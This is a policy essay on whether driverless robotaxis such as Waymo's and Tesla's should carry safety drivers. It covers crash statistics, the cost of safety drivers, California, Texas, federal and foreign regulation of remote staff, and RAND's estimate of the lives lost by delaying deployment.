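On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica after braking from 17 mph. At that speed, a person who needs a second to react travels 7.6 metres before braking, so the car may well have hit the child more gently than a human driver would have. But a careful driver might have slowed down earlier on seeing a crowd of children outside a school. The collision is presumably one of the 7 pedestrian injuries in Waymo's published figures, against an expected 93. That comparison is valid, but it can't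 show whether the car was going too fast for the street.

In October 2026, news reports said that NHTSA was looking into allegations that Tesla's robotaxis ignore the lower speed limits in school zones. If a child steps out 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 20 mph, and the car takes a second to react and then brakes hard, it stops with about 5 metres to spare. At 30 mph, the same car hits the child at 21 mph. A fleet could speed past schools for months without a collision, so its crash record would not show this risk until a child stepped out.

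The crash data also show little of the harm stalled cars cause. Waymo counts a crash when someone runs into one of its stationary cars, but not when two other vehicles collide while steering around one. It has no figure for patients whose ambulances are stuck behind one. The police data on human drivers have the same gaps, but the gaps matter more for Waymo because its cars have stopped by the hundred when traffic lights failed, and human drivers don't. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that the cars keep meeting situations they aren't prepared for as the company expands.

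Pooling the data can also hide a rise in crashes. Waymo combines every software release since 2020 in one average, and its cars now drive about 17 million miles a month. If a bad release doubled their rate of injury crashes for a month, there would be about 12 extra injury crashes, but the headline reduction would only fall from 82% to 81%. Waymo defends the pooling on the correct grounds that smaller samples give less certain results, but a regulator would still need the monthly numbers to spot a bad release.

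### Safer than a person, or safer than the same car with a driver?

Almost all of this evidence compares a driverless car with a person driving alone. But a company deciding whether to remove safety drivers is choosing between its car with one and its car without one. Suppose that over some distance human drivers would have 100 injury crashes, the driverless car 18, and the same car with an alert safety driver 12. The driverless car would be far safer than a human driver, but removing the safety driver would still cause six more injury crashes.

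Few studies compare driverless cars with automated cars that have safety drivers. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) did so in San Francisco. Waymo's driverless cars crashed less often per mile than the supervised cars, and Cruise's crashed much more often. But the study had only about a million driverless miles from Waymo and 750,000 from Cruise. Its supervised group also pooled cars that were still being tested, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of the safety driver.

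Waymo could use its own data to better compare crash rates with and without safety drivers. Schwall and colleagues considered 6.1 million supervised miles enough to detect moderate or large differences in minor crashes, and Waymo still uses safety drivers when it enters new places. The IIHS researchers counted 25 reportable crashes in supervised Waymo cars but could not calculate a rate because Waymo publishes mileage only for driverless trips.

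The crashes give some idea of how much a safety driver could still prevent. Of Waymo's 64 reportable driverless crashes, the IIHS researchers thought its car was or might have been the main contributor in 10. In 28, the car was stationary before the crash. Jang found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the vehicle in front. A safety driver in a stopped car can do very little to avoid being hit from behind. But Waymo's earlier simulations suggested that its safety drivers prevented most of the riskier collisions or made them less severe, including many that other people started, so they would probably still be of some use.

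The safety benefit of having drivers is probably small for the price, though. At $2 a mile, safety drivers for Waymo's 271.3 million miles would have cost about $543 million. By the Department of Transportation's value of $14.2 million per life, they would have had to save 38 lives to justify that cost, and Waymo's cars had probably been in no more than three fatal crashes. Even if the drivers had prevented all 183 injury crashes, the cost would have been about $3 million per crash, and most of the injuries were minor. Adding a safety driver also puts one more person at risk of being hurt in a crash.

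Waymo could not have made this calculation when it first ran cars with no one in the driver's seat in 2017, and the calculation does not apply to Tesla. Safety drivers for Tesla's 3.3 million driverless miles would have cost about $6.6 million. A car dangerous enough to kill three people on average over that distance could still complete it without a death, and preventing three deaths would be worth about $43 million.

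## What has delayed, limited or reversed the removal of drivers?

A Waymo car can drive through San Francisco with nobody aboard, but New York law would require a person behind the wheel in Manhattan, even though the software and the potential savings are the same in both cities. Legislators can keep a driver in the car regardless of the cost, and business partners who would share the losses from a crash sometimes can too.

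### California's stages

Rules that California finalised on 28 April 2026 require a company to test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to deploy driverless cars commercially. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) puts the minimum for each testing stage at 50,000 miles for an ordinary car and 500,000 miles for a heavy truck. The earlier rules had separate permits but no minimum mileage, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

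The 50,000-mile requirement is easy to meet. Safety drivers for that distance cost about $100,000 at $2 a mile, and 20 cars in full-time use could cover it in about two weeks. Meeting the requirement is also weak evidence that a car is safe. Waymo's operators in Phoenix prevented some kind of contact about once every 226,000 miles. A car that needed such an intervention four times as often would still have a 40% chance of completing 50,000 miles without one.

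The safety case is a more serious requirement. It must cover at least 14 areas, and the DMV will judge its substance, with outside experts if necessary, according to *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington. By contrast, the safety assessments that NHTSA has encouraged companies to publish for nearly a decade are voluntary, and NHTSA does not approve them. Before granting a deployment permit, the DMV must be satisfied that the car poses no "unreasonable risk", but the rules' weak point is that they do not define this term.

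Tesla still has drivers in its Bay Area cars because it lacks the permits to operate without them. Paying drivers for the required test miles can't be much of an obstacle for a company of its size. Having to show its evidence to the DMV might be a bigger obstacle, since Tesla withholds its crash descriptions from the public.

The DMV can also now order a company to put a test driver or support worker back in its cars in certain conditions, or to reduce its fleet, hours or operating domain. Under the old rules its only formal sanctions were to suspend or revoke a permit, so in August 2023 it had to negotiate a voluntary 50% cut in Cruise's fleet. A test-driver requirement would be hard to apply to Tesla's Cybercab, which has no steering wheel.

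### A stop command for remote staff

The California rules also cover remote staff. According to the California Assembly Transportation Committee, remote drivers and remote assistants must be able to immobilise a car, bring it to a controlled stop and follow instructions from emergency workers. Both need a valid driving licence, though the DMV accepts foreign ones, and remote drivers must have held theirs for three years. Since July 2026, staff who know the car's situation must answer emergency services within 30 seconds.

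The stop command is better than advice that the software may reject. But the committee's summary doesn't mention a duty to watch each car, so the command would help mainly after a crash, if an assistant connected in time.

Companies no longer have to report disengagements, but they must report mileage, system failures and "immobilizations", and hard braking during testing. A stop in a traffic lane counts as an immobilization only if someone has to retrieve the car or drive it, on the spot or remotely. After the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's cars made 1,593 long stops and drove on by themselves after more than 96% of them. Under that definition, Waymo would have had to report fewer than 64 of these stops. The new figures would therefore leave out most of the congestion caused by cars waiting for an assistant.

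California went further in a law enacted on 30 September 2026, which takes effect in July 2028. According to the official summary reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026), remote drivers will have to be in the United States and hold a licence valid in California. Companies will need enough communications capacity for peak demand and must immediately send local technicians to crashes. Cities will be able to sue for penalties, which apply when a car blocks emergency workers for more than 30 minutes, according to Engadget's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (2026).

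Legislators dropped the strictest proposals. In April, the California Senate Judiciary Committee considered a version that would also have required remote assistants to be in the United States, which would have stopped Waymo from using its Philippine staff for California. Early drafts required at least one remote worker for every three cars, and a later California Legislature analysis put the minimum at one for every five. The summary of the enacted law mentions no ratio.

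At $35 an hour for labour and 8 paid miles an hour per car, the earlier formula gives a labour cost of $1.46 per paid mile for one worker per three cars, and $0.88 for one per five. At a $3 fare, a driverless car had about $1.45 left after its other running costs, so the first draft's requirement of one worker per three cars would have used up the entire margin.

Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objects that a fixed ratio of staff to cars ignores how often cars request help and lumps together two very different jobs. The objection is sound, though Reason is a libertarian group that opposes most such mandates. A fleet whose cars rarely request help needs fewer staff, and a ratio doesn't require anyone to watch the road. A limit on how long cars wait for an answer would address the problem more directly.

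### Texas and the federal government

Texas asks much less of companies before they remove the driver. Since 28 May 2026, a company has needed state authorisation for commercial driverless operation. Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* explains that the applicant acknowledges a statement that its cars:

- can obey traffic law
- have a recording device
- comply with federal law
- can reach a minimal risk condition after a failure
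- have valid registration and title
- carry insurance or self-insurance

The applicant must also give the state's police department a plan for dealing with emergency workers. The statement includes no test mileage or requirements for remote staff. Authorisation is free and never expires.

Texas can restrict or withdraw an authorisation if a car's operation has caused serious bodily injury or is likely to, but it first gives the company time to correct the problem. The Cruise crash, in which a car dragged a pedestrian, would almost certainly have met the injury standard. California suspended Cruise immediately, whereas a company in Texas could have had a chance to fix its software before losing its authorisation. Cars that block streets without endangering anyone may never meet the standard, and cities can't restrict them because the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* (2025) bars cities from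 regulating automated driving.

The federal government regulates the vehicle and leaves most questions about its driver to the states. NHTSA can seek recalls, and its standing order requires companies to report crashes. Federal vehicle standards can still limit designs with no place for a driver. According to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Feds open probe into Musk's steering-wheel-free taxis* (2026), regulators began investigating whether the Cybercab complied with safety rules the day after Tesla started offering rides in it.

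Two bills in Congress would give the federal government a larger role. The SELF DRIVE Act would stop states from banning automated driving systems "in whole or in part", according to FreightWaves' *Self-driving bill greenlights revenue-generating rigs* (2026), so it could well override laws like New York's. A House panel advanced it by 12 votes to 11 in February, according to Fox News' *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*.

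The bill would also create a national crash database. An earlier draft would have replaced NHTSA's crash-reporting order and required quarterly reports of commercial mileage, according to FreightWaves' *2026 AV bill a game changer for heavy trucking* (2026). Mileage reports would have let outsiders calculate crash rates for companies other than Waymo, which the IIHS researchers could not do. Under the version introduced in February, a police report alone no longer makes a crash reportable.

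The BUILD America 250 Act covers commercial vehicles such as trucks and has much broader support. A House committee approved it 62 to 2 in May. It would require companies to show in a safety case that a driverless truck is at least as safe as a human-driven one. Mondaq's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2026) reports that it would also require a human operator aboard any automated vehicle that carries labelled hazardous materials or mainly children. Remote staff who drive the vehicles would need commercial licences and would have to work in the United States or its territories, according to FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework*.

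The rule for school buses and dangerous cargo keeps a person in vehicles where a single mistake could kill many people. California similarly bars driverless heavy trucks from carrying hazardous materials. Because legislators require the human in both cases, the rules are little evidence of what companies would do if they could choose.

### Places that want a person aboard

New York State requires a human driver behind the wheel. In January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing limited driverless taxi services outside New York City, but she withdrew the plan the following month for lack of support, according to WSKG's *In reversal, Hochul says no way on Waymo outside New York City* (2026). Companies can get an exemption for testing from the state's rule that a driver must keep one hand on the wheel, but they can't launch a commercial robotaxi service (WGY, *Hochul Removes Self-Driving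 Car Expansion From State Budget*, 2026). Waymo was testing eight cars in New York City at the time, each with a person in the driver's seat.

*New York City has defeated Waymo* (Popa, 2026) attributes the company's exclusion to the mayor, the taxi lobby and labour unions. Waymo has lobbied there since at least 2019. *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year Lobbying* (Jefferson, 2026) covers the first half of 2026, but $12.7 million of the $15 million came from an Uber-backed group campaigning to change insurance law. Waymo therefore spent far less than $15 million on lobbying to remove the driver.

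Massachusetts does not currently allow self-driving cars, although legislators have proposed bills that could change this (Boston 25 News' *Rideshare union speaks out against autonomous vehicles in Cambridge* (2026)). BGR's *Waymo Wants To Deploy In This State* reports only that no state law explicitly authorises fully driverless cars. Boston councillors have pursued a ban until the technology is proven safe both on the road and for the workforce.

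Minneapolis came closest to requiring safety drivers by city law. On 1 October 2026 its council voted 7–6 to require a safety driver, under the title "human safety monitor", who would be licensed and have immediate access to the steering, brakes and accelerator. Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed the ordinance the next day, calling it a "backdoor way" to ban the technology (FOX 9's *Minneapolis Mayor on robotaxi regulation veto* (2026)). Two weeks later the council fell short of the nine votes needed to override the veto (FOX 9's *Driverless rideshares*).

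Waymo also called the rule "a de facto ban", according to CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council votes to pass "human monitor" ordinance for driverless rideshares*. The costs largely support that description. The ordinance guaranteed the monitor only the minimum wage, about $16 an hour. At 8 paid miles an hour, that adds $2 per paid mile to the $1.55 of other running costs. The total of $3.55 exceeds the $3 fare. A company could run a small service at a loss, but it couldn't expect to make money by expanding it.

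Supporters named the ordinance Workers Drive Minneapolis and argued that it would protect both safety and jobs. Protecting drivers' incomes is a legitimate aim, but it requires a driver in every car no matter how safe the software becomes. A rule based on safety would let a company remove the driver once it had shown that the driver prevented little harm.

### Human roles in Germany, Britain and China

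Other countries have written roles for people into law that don't fit the American choice between a driver and no driver.

| Rules | Where the person is | What the person must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2021 law | Usually remote | Approve a manoeuvre or deactivate the car |
| UK, "user-in-charge" | In the car | Take over when the car requests it |
| UK, no user in charge | Licensed company's staff | Detect problems during a trip and respond |
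| Shenzhen, 2022 rules for cars below full automation | Driver's seat | Watch the road and take over at any time |
| China, 2023 national guidance for fully automated taxis | Remote, at most three cars each | Monitor the cars and step in during an emergency |

Germany's "technical supervisor" most closely resembles Waymo's remote assistant. If a broken-down van blocks the lane and the car can pass only by crossing a solid line, the car stops, proposes a manoeuvre and sends the supervisor the data needed to judge it. The supervisor can approve the manoeuvre, but the car must still refuse it if it would endanger people. The law does not require the supervisor to watch constantly, so this role offers no protection when the software fails to detect a pedestrian. It also has the weakness that the school-bus mistake in Austin exposed in Waymo's system.

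Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a person who can take the controls is not liable for how the car drives itself but must respond when it requests a handover. If nobody aboard has that role, a licensed operator must oversee the trip. The Act's safety principles must aim for the standard of a "careful and competent" human driver, which is higher than that of the average driver. In 2025 the government planned to bring the whole system into force in the second half of 2027.

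Chinese cities reduced supervision in steps. Beijing moved the safety worker from the driver's seat to the passenger seat in 2022, and allowed some cars to run with nobody aboard in 2023. National guidance limited each remote worker to three cars, which is much closer to real supervision than Waymo's 43 cars per assistant. Regulators loosened that limit soon after companies wanted to expand.

### A truck maker, insurers and investors

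In May 2025 Aurora began running driverless trucks between Dallas and Houston. Later that month, it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of Paccar, which had built the trucks. Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, wrote that Paccar had asked for this because the trucks contained prototype parts. He said the observer was not necessary for safety and the software would still do all the driving, including pulling over when something went wrong.

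Texas law allowed Aurora's trucks to run with nobody on board, and no crash had prompted the return of an observer to the driver's seat. Paccar had a reason to be cautious that Aurora lacked, because it would have shared the bad publicity and perhaps the legal costs of a crash, while Aurora stood to gain most of the savings from removing the driver. The return was only a partial reversal, since an observer whose job is not to drive gives less protection than a safety driver.

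Few robotaxi companies have a partner with that kind of leverage. Tesla builds its own cars, so no outside manufacturer can make such a request. Drivers have less power than truck makers to resist their removal, although unions have turned to legislatures and courts. The Teamsters have threatened legal action over California's new truck rules. *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026) reports litigation as driverless trucks move from testing to deployment.

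Insurers could in theory make removal too expensive by charging more for a risky car. The earlier cost table uses assumed annual costs of $9,600 for insurance and $140,000 for a safety driver. If the premium stayed at $9,600 with a driver aboard, the driverless premium would have to rise nearly sixteenfold before keeping the driver was cheaper. An insurer might instead refuse to cover the car, but California and Texas both let companies insure themselves. Alphabet and Tesla, the two most important companies, can easily afford to, so insurers have less influence over them than over small companies.

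Investors have both encouraged and limited the removal of drivers. SoftBank's conditional payment gave Cruise a reason to remove the driver, but General Motors later cut off Cruise's funding. Investors care about a crash mainly when it threatens the permits or brand their investment depends on, so their concern usually comes after the crash.

### Does safety decide which companies survive?

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more optimistic in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread gradually, as earlier technologies did, and especially slowly where errors are dangerous. They argue that safety has helped determine which self-driving companies survive. If so, a company that removes its drivers too early saves on wages for a while but then loses its business, and competition favours firms that wait.

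Waymo kept drivers in most of its Phoenix cars for years and now has by far the largest record of driverless operation. Cruise expanded despite San Francisco's complaints, then lost its permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Uber gave up its self-driving division in 2020, two years after one of its cars killed Elaine Herzberg.

A California regulator suspended Cruise's permits, largely because the company had concealed what happened. That suspension, rather than passengers choosing a safer rival, drove Cruise out of business. Market pressure on Cruise was strong because California could close the market.

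The strongest counterexample is Tesla, which expanded to eight driverless markets in Texas and Florida within a year of removing its first monitors, even though its monitored cars had a poor crash record in Austin. Its later safety figures are better, so the market may be rewarding improvement. But Tesla also had profits from selling cars and a state government that asked for little evidence. A small company with the same early record would probably have struggled to raise money.

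There are also too few companies to test the theory properly. Of Uber, Cruise, Waymo and Tesla, the two that gave up their robotaxi programmes were Uber and Cruise, which had the notorious pedestrian crashes. If two of the four had failed at random, there would still have been a one-in-six chance of it being those two. Argo AI had no comparable crash, but it closed in 2022 because Ford and Volkswagen stopped funding it. Waymo may have been patient and survived because its parent is rich, in which case safety did not cause its success.

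Chance affects individual crashes too. Cruise's car hit the woman only because a Nissan had thrown her into its lane. Cruise was responsible for the faulty software, but the fault could have gone unnoticed for much longer if she had landed a few feet away. A market that reacts to crashes harms unlucky companies as well as careless ones, and some careless companies escape harm until they have a crash.

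### The cost of delay in lives

Keeping driverless cars off the road can also kill people, because humans continue to drive instead. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves studied this for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared allowing automated cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. In their model, they varied factors such as how quickly the cars would spread and improve, and added up road deaths over the following decades.

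Allowing automated cars on the road once they were 10% safer than human drivers saved more lives than waiting for better ones in nearly all the short-term scenarios and every long-term scenario. In some long-term scenarios, waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths. For example, suppose automated cars replace driving that would otherwise kill 1,000 people a year. If the cars are 10% safer, they save 100 lives a year. Waiting ten years for a better version gives up about 1,000 lives, and people would start adopting the cars only after that.

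The result depends heavily on the assumptions that the cars are already safer and that they will keep improving. If the first version is 10% more dangerous than human drivers, 1,000 more people die over the same ten years. An early disaster could also turn the public against the technology and delay the safer version that was supposed to follow.

A regulator would find it almost impossible to verify a 10% improvement in advance. Over 25 billion miles, human drivers at the national rate would cause about 270 deaths. Cars that were 10% safer would cause about 27 fewer, roughly the smallest difference that a standard statistical test could distinguish from chance. Those 25 billion miles are more than 90 times the distance Waymo has driven without anyone at the wheel. The policy is therefore hard to apply unless regulators rely on injuries, which are much more common than deaths.

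On injuries, Waymo now appears to meet RAND's 75% standard as well as the 10% one. Its driverless cars were in about 55 fewer serious crashes than expected over 271 million miles. If Waymo matched that record in New York and drove 50 million miles a year there, keeping it out would mean about ten more serious crashes a year. The benefit would be smaller if many passengers switched from the subway, because those trips would add cars to the road rather than replace human drivers. Waymo's product chief, Saswat Panigrahi, has argued that safety alone is enough reason to allow the cars. For Waymo, that argument is now fairly strong.

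It was much weaker for Uber in 2018, and Tesla's driverless cars have covered too few miles to settle the question for deaths.

The RAND comparison is between automated and human-driven cars, not between automated cars with and without a safety driver. A company can put safer software on the road while keeping a driver in the seat, so requiring a safety driver does not directly cause deaths. The requirement leads to more deaths only if the driver's wages keep the fleet small and people continue to drive themselves. For a company still testing a few hundred cars, that effect is small, and the information and protection that a safety driver provides are most valuable at that stage.
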